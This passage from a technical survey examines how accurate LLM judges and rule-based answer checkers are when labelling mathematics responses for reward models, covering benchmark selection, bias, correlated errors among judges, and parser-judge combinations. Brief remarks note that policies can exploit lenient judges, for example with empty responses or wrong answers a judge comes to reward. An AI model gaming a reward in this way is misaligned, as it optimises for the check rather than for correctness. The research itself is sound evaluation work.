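The additions still helped. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 84.0% accuracy on the team's test. The formula examples alone raised this to 86.7%, the error-based examples alone to 86.4%, and both together to 87.5%.

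### The same judge on different tests

Published accuracy figures for judges depend heavily on how the researchers chose the responses to test them on. The table below gives results for the smallest xVerify model, GPT-4o when it gives its verdict immediately, and the largest CompassVerifier.

| Test | Responses in it | xVerify 0.5B | GPT-4o | CompassVerifier 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, test set | 6,122 from the same datasets as the training data | 96.9% | 96.4% | – |
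| Chen and colleagues, generalisation set | 6,468 from other datasets | 95.5% | 96.2% | – |
| Li and colleagues | 3,989 from one reasoning model | 88.8% | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,817 that earlier judges had disputed | 79.8% | 76.4% | 90.8% |
| A second VerifyBench, hard part | Responses to questions with long, complex references | 77.9% | – | 89.7% |

These judges are well behind current models, so their percentages are an outdated guide to what is possible. The differences between tests are more useful. GPT-4o's accuracy is about 20 points lower on Liu and colleagues' test than on Chen and colleagues', mainly because Liu and colleagues removed the easy responses. For example, if 90% of responses are easy, a judge that labels 99% of those and 75% of the rest correctly has an overall accuracy of 96.6%, which falls to 75% when the easy responses are removed.

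The filtering also put the Qwen2.5 models at a disadvantage, because the test contains responses on which they had disagreed, and at least one of them had usually been wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 57.9% across the four subject areas, while calling every response incorrect would have been right for 61% of the test.

Liu and colleagues also excluded some difficult cases, namely proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers for which the acceptable rounding was unclear. The test is therefore a poor guide to how a judge would grade 0.33 when the reference answer is 1/3.

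Two benchmarks share the name VerifyBench, and their scores aren't interchangeable. Li and colleagues' version has questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with one response from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Two people labelled each response and a third reviewed the label. In total, 45% of the responses were correct. The other version draws on existing open datasets and has responses from several models. At least two people checked each label.

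Liu and colleagues tested how much the prompt affects a judge's accuracy on the hard part of that second benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 was right 81.8% of the time with their own prompt and 78.6% with the benchmark's. The same change lowered the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by about 15 points. A published accuracy therefore applies only to a particular combination of model and prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt needs to measure accuracy again.

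ByteDance tested its two judges on an even more selective set of 456 human-labelled examples, which it chose because Seed-Verifier gave unstable verdicts on them. Seed-Verifier was right on 82.7% of these (79 errors) and Seed-Thinking-Verifier on 99.3% (3 errors). ByteDance didn't choose any examples for being difficult for Seed-Thinking-Verifier, so this comparison favours the judge that reasons. On training examples, Seed-Verifier was right more than 98% of the time and Seed-Thinking-Verifier more than 99%.

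Reasoning fixed many of the test cases that were difficult for Seed-Verifier, but the test doesn't measure how many labels would change in an ordinary training set. If such cases made up 3% of responses, and both judges were equally accurate on the rest, reasoning would raise overall accuracy by about half a percentage point.

### Testing only on disagreements

Aggarwal and colleagues built Principia VerifyBench to find out whether to trust o3 or Math-Verify when they disagree. They took 200 answers from responses by two GPT-OSS models, 100 that only Math-Verify had accepted and 100 that only o3 had accepted. Eight people labelled the answers, two to each, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both labellers agreed.

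o3 was right on 158 of the 168, or 94.05%. Math-Verify was right on the other 10, or 5.95%. The two figures have to add up to 100%, because exactly one of two opposite verdicts must be right.

Neither figure is an overall accuracy. Let d be the share of all responses on which the two disagree, and g their accuracy when they agree, which must be the same for both. If the 168 answers are typical of their disagreements, the overall accuracies are

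o3: (1 − d)g + 0.94d
Math-Verify: (1 − d)g + 0.06d.

Suppose o3 and Math-Verify disagree on 5% of responses. If they are right 99% of the time when they agree, o3's overall accuracy is 98.8% and Math-Verify's is 94.4%. If they are right only 80% of the time when they agree, the figures are 80.7% and 76.3%. Principia VerifyBench can't be used to tell these cases apart because it leaves out all answers on which the two agreed, including those both judged incorrectly.

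The same selection explains why Math-Verify appears much less reliable here than in the earlier findings. It accepted 93 of the 168 answers, and 88 of those were wrong, whereas Huang and colleagues had found that at least 99% of the mathematics answers it accepted were right. Aggarwal and colleagues included these 93 answers only because o3 had rejected them, so they may be a tiny fraction of everything that Math-Verify accepts.

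Taking equal numbers of each kind of disagreement could also have distorted the result, but it made little difference here. o3 was right on 93.3% of the answers it accepted and 94.6% of those it rejected, so any other mix would give a figure between the two. The 32 excluded answers matter more, because if people couldn't agree on them, they were probably difficult for o3 as well. Its accuracy on all 200 would be between 79% and 95%, depending on how many of the 32 it got right.

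The evidence is strong for choosing between o3 and Math-Verify on complicated formulas, but weaker for choosing among language models. GPT-OSS-120B got 160 of the 168 right, two more than o3. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, got 155, one more than the largest CompassVerifier. These differences are too small to rank the judges, but they cast doubt on the need for a specially trained one. CompassVerifier was far ahead of every general model on Liu and colleagues' own test, but the general models had to give immediate verdicts, and the test responses came from the same collection as CompassVerifier's training data.

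### What an average can hide

Overall accuracy can be high even if a judge recognises few correct answers of a particular kind. Researchers therefore often report a second measure, F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The checker that labelled 1,000 responses in the first section had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.90, so its F1 is 0.91. Unlike accuracy, F1 does not count wrong answers that were correctly rejected.

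On Chen and colleagues' generalisation set, the smallest xVerify model had an overall accuracy of 95.5%. On the mathematics questions, its accuracy was 91.9% and its F1 only 0.80. Good results on classification and multiple-choice questions raised its overall accuracy. The figures for all the judges imply that about a fifth of the mathematics responses were correct, so a program that rejected every one would have been about 80% accurate. On these questions, the xVerify model made roughly one error for every two correct responses it accepted.

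Overall accuracy can also understate how well a checker does on the questions it is designed for. In the same set, Chen and colleagues included classification and short-answer questions, which Math-Verify isn't designed to check. Its overall accuracy was 55.5%, 40 points below the small xVerify model's, but on mathematics it was 87.7%, about 4 points below xVerify's.

Li and colleagues' results have a similar gap. A 9-billion-parameter xVerify model had the highest overall accuracy of the judges that received whole responses, 91.0%, but its recall in mathematics was only 54%, so it rejected nearly half of the correct mathematics responses. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a lower overall accuracy, 83.5%, but a recall of 92% in mathematics. The overall ranking would therefore be a bad guide to which judge keeps more of the correct mathematics responses.

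The most extreme case is GPT-4o on the 343 responses with formula answers in Liu and colleagues' test, where its accuracy was 67.2% but its F1 was 0.11. On multiple-choice questions in the same test, its F1 was 0.82. Together with the other judges' scores, the formula figures imply that GPT-4o accepted only about 7 of roughly 100 correct formulas. Rejecting all 343 responses would have given about the same accuracy. A developer who used that judge and prompt to label similarly difficult formula questions would lose nearly all the positive examples.

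## Systematic errors of judges

A judge is biased if its chance of error depends on some property of the question or the response, such as how hard the question is or which model wrote the response. Otherwise its errors are random. Two judges can have the same error rates even if only one is biased. Suppose each wrongly accepts 60 of 600 incorrect responses, so a is 0.10 for both. The first has a 10% chance of accepting any incorrect response. The second accepts 60 of the 100 longest ones and none of the other 500. The first judge's errors have no pattern for a reward model to learn, but a reward model trained on the second judge's labels may learn to score long responses higher.

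Asking each judge for several verdicts also helps only the first, because the second accepts the same 60 responses every time. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal a bias, so researchers compare error rates between groups of responses to look for one.

### Judging without a reference

A judge without a reference answer has to work out whether a response is right. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) tested how well judges do this. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and another 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning came from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses. The study excluded the 14% of cases without a clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges, with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference that a person had written or corrected.

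The table gives three judges' agreement with the human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level).

| Judge | Had the judge answered the question correctly? | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
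| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly, and their own wrong answers were of little use. A human reference removed most of the problem, and even the small Qwen model with a reference agreed with the markers more than GPT-4o did without one. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.81 on the questions it answered wrongly has a margin of error of 0.13. Kappa also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses, which differs between these questions and the ones it answered correctly, so the 0.81 doesn't mean that GPT-4o judges best on questions it can't answer.

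The reference given to a judge must be correct, but a model can write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 when they were given human references and 0.61 when they were given GPT-4o's own answers, a difference within the margin of error. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to make them wrong. References written by a model still need to be checked, because GPT-4 wrote the original references for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and 15 of those references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

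*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar benefit on 500 pairs of answers. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones, was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference. Part of the gain from the reference was automatic, because the correct answers repeated it. When the judge looked for errors in summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, a reference led it to flag correct sentences. References therefore suit questions with one right answer better than open-ended writing.

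### Overruling the reference

Judges don't always follow the reference they receive. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to mark responses against them. Half of the responses matched the new reference and half matched the original. A judge that followed its instructions would accept the first half and reject the second.

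Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name. Others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5. The table gives accuracy on a set of science questions, where most judges' accuracy dropped the most.

| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement | Original reference | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
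| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, immediate verdict | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

A judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Llama scored only 36.2%, so it must have accepted at least 28% of the responses that contradicted the reference it was given. Across all the judges, the most common error was rejecting responses that matched the replacement reference.

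The judges were evidently relying on what they had learned in training. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the replacement, its accuracy barely changed. Accuracy fell more when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and more for stable facts than for facts that change quickly.

Firmer instructions only partly helped GPT-4o. With random replacements on the science questions, they reduced its drop from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points, while asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2. With plausible replacements, reasoning reduced the drop from 22.0 to 17.8 points. The plausible replacements are a better guide to labelling because real answer keys rarely contain random answers.

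*Task Matters* (2025) also describes GPT-4o favouring its own knowledge over reference answers in a check of 50 examples. It suggests that stronger models may do this more, based on GPT-5.2's results on other tasks where a text conflicts with what the model has learned. However, the direct test of GPT-5 is evidence against this, with a drop of at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets.

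A judge that overrules a wrong reference answer can produce a correct label, and Krumdick and colleagues saw judges do this. But the developer can't tell from the label whether the judge used the reference answer or its own. If a judge has learned the same misconception as many of the models it marks, overruling a correct reference answer will reward that misconception.

### Strong authors and hard problems

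When a judge has no reference answer, its errors also depend on which model wrote the response. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge one another's responses, including answers to 2,347 mathematics problems. As mentioned earlier, the judge Qwen2.5 72B detected 68% of the wrong responses from Llama 3.1 8B but 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3 32B.

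Zhou and colleagues compared the models on problems that all of them had sometimes got wrong, so the gap isn't just due to the stronger model failing on different problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Such a response contains few inconsistencies for a judge to detect.

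In a pool from several models, the strong ones get more "correct" labels both because they give more correct responses and because this bias makes the judge accept more of their wrong ones. Training a reward model on these labels pushes it further towards favouring the strong models' style over correct answers. The bias may also grow during reinforcement learning as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi caution that this is still a hypothesis for judges with references, because the main evidence comes from judges without them and from tests outside training.

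False rejections depend more on the problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same study found that judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a mistake in their solution could lead them to reject a correct response. Zhou and colleagues found such mistakes in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, which leaves most of those rejections unexplained.

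Rejecting correct responses and accepting wrong ones both do the most damage when correct responses are rare. Suppose 2 of 64 responses to a hard problem are correct, and a judge rejects half of the correct responses and accepts a third of the wrong ones. On average, it labels 1 correct response and about 21 wrong ones as correct.

On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's balanced accuracy rose almost in line with its own ability to solve problems, but on hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 0.65. All the models in these comparisons are now old, so current judges should cope with harder problems. However, the team's tests with reasoning models also showed the dependence on the strength of the model that wrote the response.

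### Lenient and strict judges

Language model judges are often too lenient. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge tested by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of incorrect responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some judges accept responses with no content, which is especially dangerous if a policy can learn to produce them.

Other judges are strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with those of human markers:

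| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Because these are shares of all the answers, the false negative rate is 10.8 / 72.0, or 15.0%, and the false positive rate is 0.9 / 28.0, or 3.2%. The judge rejected correct answers about as often as the MATH-500 judge did, but accepted incorrect ones only a tenth as often. Many of its errors were on answers that were factually accurate but gave too little detail. Whether such answers are correct depends partly on the marking policy, so clearer instructions might remove some of the disagreement.

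A reward model used as a checker can be even stricter. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the 7-billion-parameter AceMath reward model accepted 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The researchers made the incorrect responses by corrupting correct ones, and such errors may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

Developers can make a judge stricter without changing the model. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) had a judge score responses from 1 to 5, counted only scores of 4 and 5 as correct, and treated any malformed verdict as a rejection.

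### Responses from the judge's own family

Judges may prefer the style of responses from their own model or related models, which matters for correctness labels if it leads them to accept more of those responses' errors. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, judges accepted their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models. The gap was particularly large when judges had no reference or used their own answer as the reference. A human reference reduced it.

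That comparison exaggerates any favouritism. When a model judges its own wrong responses, it got every one of those questions wrong, and judges without a reference answer do badly on such questions whoever wrote the response. Many of other models' wrong responses are to questions that the judge can answer. A fairer comparison would use only questions that the judge got wrong.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing judges on the same responses. Three judges from different providers marked short answers in English and Swahili. The researchers counted how often each judge accepted an answer that the other two rejected, and compared the rate for models from the judge's own provider with the rate for other models. They found no meaningful difference in either language. This method would miss any favouritism that all three judges shared.

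An earlier study, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), also reports no significant preference when judges had reference answers. The bias ran the other way in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, where a judge fine-tuned from Qwen2.5 14B undervalued that model's free-text answers more than any other model's. Family preference therefore looks like a smaller risk than the other biases when responses have references. A developer can check for it by comparing the judge's false positive rates for each answering model on the same questions.

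### Judges that make the same mistakes

A majority vote of several judges works well if their errors are independent, but much less well if they tend to be wrong about the same responses.

Suppose each judge is wrong 10% of the time. In the independent case, each judge's errors are unrelated to the others'. In the correlated case, all the judges give the same verdict on a random 40% of responses, with that shared verdict also wrong 10% of the time, and they judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.4.

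| Judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 4.1% |

In the correlated case, adding more judges can't bring the error rate below 4%, because the judges all vote alike on 40% of responses and are wrong on 10% of those.

Real judges can be about this strongly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the most common one among 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. For k judges, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is roughly

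k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth no more than 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of questions, and its best member on 71.8%. If the judges had kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some questions being harder than others. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors.

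Choosing judges from different companies didn't remove the correlation between them. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

These questions are often ambiguous, and the judges had no reference answer, so the correlation could differ when judges compare answers with a key. But Kohli found a similar result on paired responses with a fixed right choice. There the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes, and the panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best judge.

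*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors among language models grading against written criteria. On 92 medical items that a specialised grading model had got wrong, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected from independent errors. The three models' combined verdict never beat the most accurate single judge, though that judge had an advantage because the researchers picked it using the same data.

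Voting can still be useful when nobody knows which judge is best. *Reference-Guided Verdict* reports that combining three judges, each given the reference answers, raised agreement with people to a kappa of 0.79. Kohli notes that a panel can beat its average member without beating its best member. Finding the best judge requires responses with trusted labels.

### Allowing for overlapping votes

A better voting rule gives less weight to judges that repeat one another. Suppose judges A and B always give the same verdict and are right 80% of the time, while judge C makes independent errors and is right 85% of the time. A and B accept a response, and C rejects it. If correct and incorrect responses are equally common, treating A and B as independent gives odds of

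(0.80 / 0.20) × (0.80 / 0.20) × (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 2.8

that the response is correct, or a probability of 74%. Since B adds nothing to A, the factor for their vote should appear only once. The odds are then about 0.7, which is a probability of 41%, and the label changes to incorrect.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, generalise this. Let vⱼ be 1 if judge j accepts a response and 0 if not. In adapted notation, their most general rule estimates the log-odds that the response is correct as

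w₀ + Σ wⱼvⱼ + Σ uⱼₖvⱼvₖ,

where the second sum covers every pair of judges. The weights uⱼₖ adjust for pairs that accept the response together. They drop out if the judges' votes depend on one another in the same way for correct and incorrect responses. A simple weighted vote is then enough, provided the weights allow for overlap.

The pair terms matter when agreement between judges is itself evidence of whether a response is correct. In an extreme case that the researchers analyse, every judge accepts half of the correct responses and half of the incorrect ones, so a single vote gives no information about correctness. But the judges vote alike much more often on one kind of response than on the other. The votes don't help a rule that assumes independence, while the best rule's error rate approaches zero as more judges vote.

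Balasubramanian and colleagues used ten judges and got better results than standard methods on three datasets, covering relevance, toxicity and summaries. Gupta and Joshi cite another method that accounts for shared causes of error and that beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Neither result shows how much such methods would improve correctness labels.

Kohli found that methods that estimate each judge's accuracy but ignore correlations between judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. Weights based on those correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on the paired responses, or about 1.4 percentage points, but did worse than a simple majority vote on another dataset.

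Unanimous errors limit all these methods. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 questions and were right on 290 of them. Overriding every unanimous verdict would spoil ten correct labels for each error it could fix. Finding the 29 errors requires information from outside the panel, such as a reference answer or a human check.

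## Combining parsers with judges, and what it costs

Judges can recover many of the correct answers that rule-based checkers reject, but they cost more and accept more wrong ones. A developer can combine the two in three simple ways:

- The judge reviews only the responses that the checker rejected, and can change their labels to correct.
- The judge reviews only the responses that the checker accepted, and can veto them.
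- The checker and the judge both label every response, and the developer discards the ones on which they disagree.

### Error rates of each combination

Let a₁ and b₁ be the checker's false positive and false negative rates, and a₂ and b₂ the judge's. When the judge reviews rejections, a correct response ends up with the wrong label only if the checker and the judge both reject it. The combined false negative rate is

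b = b₁b₂.

An incorrect response ends up with the wrong label if the checker accepts it, or if the checker rejects it and the judge then accepts it. The combined false positive rate is

a = a₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂.

The judge's two rates must come from responses that the checker rejected, because the judge sees no others.

Suppose a₁ is 0.5%, a₂ is 4%, and b₁ and b₂ are both 10%. Then a is 0.5% + 99.5% × 4%, or about 4.5%, and b is 10% × 10%, or 1%. Adding the judge cuts the false negative rate to a tenth and makes the false positive rate about nine times as high. For every 1,000 correct responses, 90 more get the right label, and for every 1,000 incorrect ones, about 40 more get the wrong label.

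A veto swaps the forms of the two formulas. The false positive rate becomes a₁a₂ and the false negative rate becomes b₁ + (1 − b₁)b₂, where the judge's rates, a₂ and b₂, are now measured on responses the checker accepted. The table compares the options for 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses, assuming that the judge's error rates don't depend on the checker's decision.

| Method | Correct responses labelled incorrect | Incorrect responses labelled correct | Discarded |
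|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Judge alone | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Judge reviews rejections | 10 | 45 | 0 |
| Judge can veto acceptances | 190 | Fewer than 1 | 0 |
| Keep only agreements | 10 | Fewer than 1 | 180 correct, 45 incorrect |

The veto removes about 5 false positives and adds 90 false negatives, which is a bad tradeoff when the checker rarely accepts wrong answers. It makes more sense for answers the checker accepted under its looser rules. A developer could send the judge only the responses where the parser fell back on the last number in the text, or where the two answers matched only within a tolerance.

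Keeping only agreements leaves very few wrong labels, but it discards 18% of the correct responses, mostly those with unusual or complicated answers.

### Measuring the judge on the right responses

A judge's published error rate usually comes from a full mix of easy and hard responses, but the responses that a checker rejects are harder. Huang and colleagues measured judges on both the full mix and the rejected responses, so their results can be used to test the formula for b. The table uses their figures for general-verifier, a trained verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, run after Math-Verify. The responses came from the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in their earlier tests.

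| Question set | Correct responses Math-Verify missed | Judge missed, of all correct responses | Judge missed, of those Math-Verify had missed | Combined recall, predicted | Combined recall, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 4.9% | 1.7% | 7% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| DeepScaleR | 6.5% | 3.5% | 20% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| ORZ-Math | 4.7% | 2.0% | 11% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 12.3% | 4.2% | 16% | 98.0% | 97.6% |

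Each prediction is the product of the first and third columns of figures, and is close to the measured result. On DeepScaleR, the judge's overall miss rate of 3.5% would have given a predicted combined miss rate of 0.2% instead of the actual 1.3%, because a judge is more likely to mislabel the answers that a checker mislabels.

The judge's acceptances are less reliable on these responses too. Huang and colleagues also tested a small DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size. When it accepted Skywork-OR1 responses that Math-Verify had rejected, it was right only 52% of the time, compared with 86% for general-verifier. The precision of the combination was still about 95%, because most of the acceptances came from Math-Verify. Overall precision can therefore be high even when the judge adds almost as many errors as it fixes.

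The comparison isn't entirely fair to the small reasoning model, which received only the two answers, while general-verifier also received the question. Even a weak judge can do well when it runs after a checker. On DeepScaleR, the reasoning model recognised 77% of the correct responses on its own and 97% when combined with Math-Verify. Huang and colleagues explain that small models sometimes overthink easy cases, which the checker settles first.

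### Labels for a hidden-state reward model

Li and Zhu combined an answer parser with an LLM judge to label about 255,000 responses to mathematics problems in two stages. The labels were for HSRM, their reward model that reads another model's internal activations.

A rule-based checker first compared each response's final answer with the reference, using the last number in the text if the parser found nothing more specific. If the two matched, the checker labelled the response correct, and Li and Zhu describe that label as "locked in".

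Second, a judge reviewed everything that the checker hadn't accepted, including responses from which the parser had extracted nothing. It received the problem, the whole response and the reference answer. The judge changed 7,788 labels (3.1% of the total), 7,650 from incorrect to correct and 138 from correct to incorrect.

The 138 changes from correct to incorrect contradict the description of the method, because the judge couldn't have made them if every accepted label was locked. The judge may also have reviewed some accepted responses, perhaps those with several possible final answers. These changes affect only about 0.05% of the labels, but they make it unclear whether Li and Zhu had the judge review only rejected responses or also let it overturn some acceptances.

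Li and Zhu say they expected most changes to be from incorrect to correct, because strict rules are precise but miss correct answers in unusual forms. That is probably true of their checker, but the figures are weak evidence for it. A judge that sees mostly rejections can change few labels from correct to incorrect, however many wrong answers the checker accepted.

The 7,650 changes also can't all be counted as repairs. With C correct and I incorrect responses, the expected number of labels changed to correct is

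Cb₁(1 − b₂) + I(1 − a₁)a₂.

The first term counts real repairs and the second counts new errors. If a quarter of the 255,000 responses were incorrect and the judge wrongly accepted 4% of those it reviewed, it would have made about 2,500 new errors, a third of the 7,650. Li and Zhu don't name the judge or report its error rates, so the real number could be much lower or higher. Reading a random sample of the changed labels would settle the question with little work. *TinyV* did this with 200 responses that both of its judges had accepted after the parser rejected them.

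The 3.1% is also specific to this mix of problems. Going by Li and Zhu's sample sizes, about 58% of the responses were to grade-school problems, whose answers are mostly plain numbers. A set with more formulas would probably need more changes. The same method also produced the labels for testing HSRM. If the judge consistently favoured some kind of wrong answer, HSRM could learn to favour it too, and that would count as success in the test.

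### Recovering problems for OpenR1-Math

Hugging Face released OpenR1-Math in February 2025 as a set of correct solutions for fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1 generated about 800,000 responses to 400,000 problems, usually two per problem and sometimes four. Each response could be up to 16,000 tokens long. Math-Verify found at least one correct response for about 220,000 of the problems (55%).

Some of the other problems had reference answers that Math-Verify couldn't parse. Hugging Face took a subset of the rejected problems and removed responses that were unfinished or had an empty reference answer. Llama 3.3 70B, a general model from Meta, then judged the rest. It wrote two or three sentences comparing the answers before labelling them equivalent, different or ambiguous. This recovered 28,000 problems.

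The judge's prompt instructs it to ignore differences in the "order of coordinate pairs or solutions". This is risky because a judge that follows it could accept the point (3, −1) when the reference is (−1, 3).

It is also unclear how much of the final set depends on the judge. Adding the 28,000 recovered problems to 220,000 gives 248,000, yet Hugging Face puts the final total at 220,000. A developer told a reader who asked about this that the judge had reviewed rejections only from the default part of the set, which has 94,000 problems, but that doesn't explain the total. If all the recovered problems are in the default part, they make up about 30% of it, and the judge's false positives could matter a great deal there.

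The set was for fine-tuning on correct solutions, so a correct response that both Math-Verify and the judge rejected was just left out. If a developer reused the labels to train a reward model, the same response would appear as an example of a wrong answer. Errors that only make a fine-tuning set smaller can therefore directly harm a reward model.

### Using a judge alone

Another team used a judge instead of a parser to check the mathematics responses in OpenThoughts-114k. DeepSeek-R1 first answered 173,000 questions in mathematics, programming and science. The judge compared the mathematics responses with reference solutions, and the team checked the programs with test cases. After filtering, 114,000 examples remained. According to Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*, the judge kept more data than the Math-Verify parser and led to better models.

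*OpenThoughts* (2025) gives the figures for models trained on each version. The scores in this table use Math-Verify to grade the models' answers.

| Filter for mathematics | Examples kept | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 114,000 | 44.0% | 89.0% |
| Math-Verify | 83,000 | 22.7% | 82.2% |

The judge's version had 37% more examples, so its advantage may come from the amount of data, the kinds of questions it kept or the accuracy of the labels. For example, some of the mathematics questions ask for proofs, which a judge can accept but a parser can't match with a reference.

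The choice of checker for the final test also mattered. The MATH-500 score of the model trained on Math-Verify's selection fell from 82.2% to 55.0% when an older program extracted the answers. That drop is four times the difference between the two models in the table.

Filtering doesn't always help fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.0% after training on unfiltered data and 41.9% after training on the filtered set. For a 32-billion-parameter model, filtering raised the average from 62.1% to 64.5%. Developers fine-tuning on responses can consider skipping the labels, but training an outcome reward model requires them.

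### Small judges during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the next policy update usually can't start until the rewards are computed, so a slow judge delays training. Huang and colleagues used the small DeepSeek reasoning model to recheck answers that Math-Verify had rejected while they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on DeepScaleR. The judge ran on the same processors as the policy, and the software moved it out of the processors' memory when it was idle.

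The model trained with both Math-Verify and the judge averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with Math-Verify alone, but training took 25.7% longer. In the earlier test on this question set, the judge had recovered only about half of the correct responses that Math-Verify missed, so a combination can be useful without being very accurate. Combining Math-Verify with general-verifier raised the score on a science benchmark from 41.4% to 45.0%. Math-Verify had missed more than half of the correct answers in the science training set, so the judge had more to recover. However, one of the other judges tried in this role began to reward wrong answers during training.

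*TinyV* presents a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, also called TinyV, that reviews answers Prime Verifier has rejected. The judge receives the question, the reference and the extracted answer, and returns only "True" or "False". The researchers collected 638,000 examples. Some were rejected responses from their audit. For the others, a larger model rewrote answers in different forms, such as a decimal in place of a fraction, and language models then labelled the results. The researchers trained the judge on a balanced sample of 159,000 examples.

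TinyV made each training step about 6% longer. Compared with using Prime Verifier alone, it raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.6 points for one policy and 2.8 for another. The gains would probably be smaller on ordinary data, because the researchers trained on questions where Prime Verifier had rejected correct responses. Most of the improvement came from a benchmark of 250 questions with answers that are hard to check. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. Prime Verifier graded those three, so it may have missed some real improvements.

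Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported, so its combined false positive rate, a, can't be calculated. The training gains don't measure how many wrong answers it accepted.

The researchers also trained a version that writes an analysis before its verdict. Policies trained with the two versions performed about equally well, but training took 53.73 hours with the written analysis and 18.71 hours without it. If the 6% overhead applies to the whole shorter run, one-word verdicts took about one hour of that run, and verdicts with written analyses would have taken about 36 hours of the longer one.

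### How many responses reach the judge

When a judge reviews rejections, its share of the responses is

s = pb₁ + (1 − p)(1 − a₁),

where p is the base rate. The first term is the correct responses that the checker missed, and the second is the incorrect ones that it rejected. With the checker's error rates from the earlier example, the shares are as follows:

| Correct responses | Judge reviews rejections | Judge reviews acceptances | Judge labels everything |
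|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 9% | 100% |
| 40% | 64% | 36% | 100% |
| 80% | 28% | 72% | 100% |

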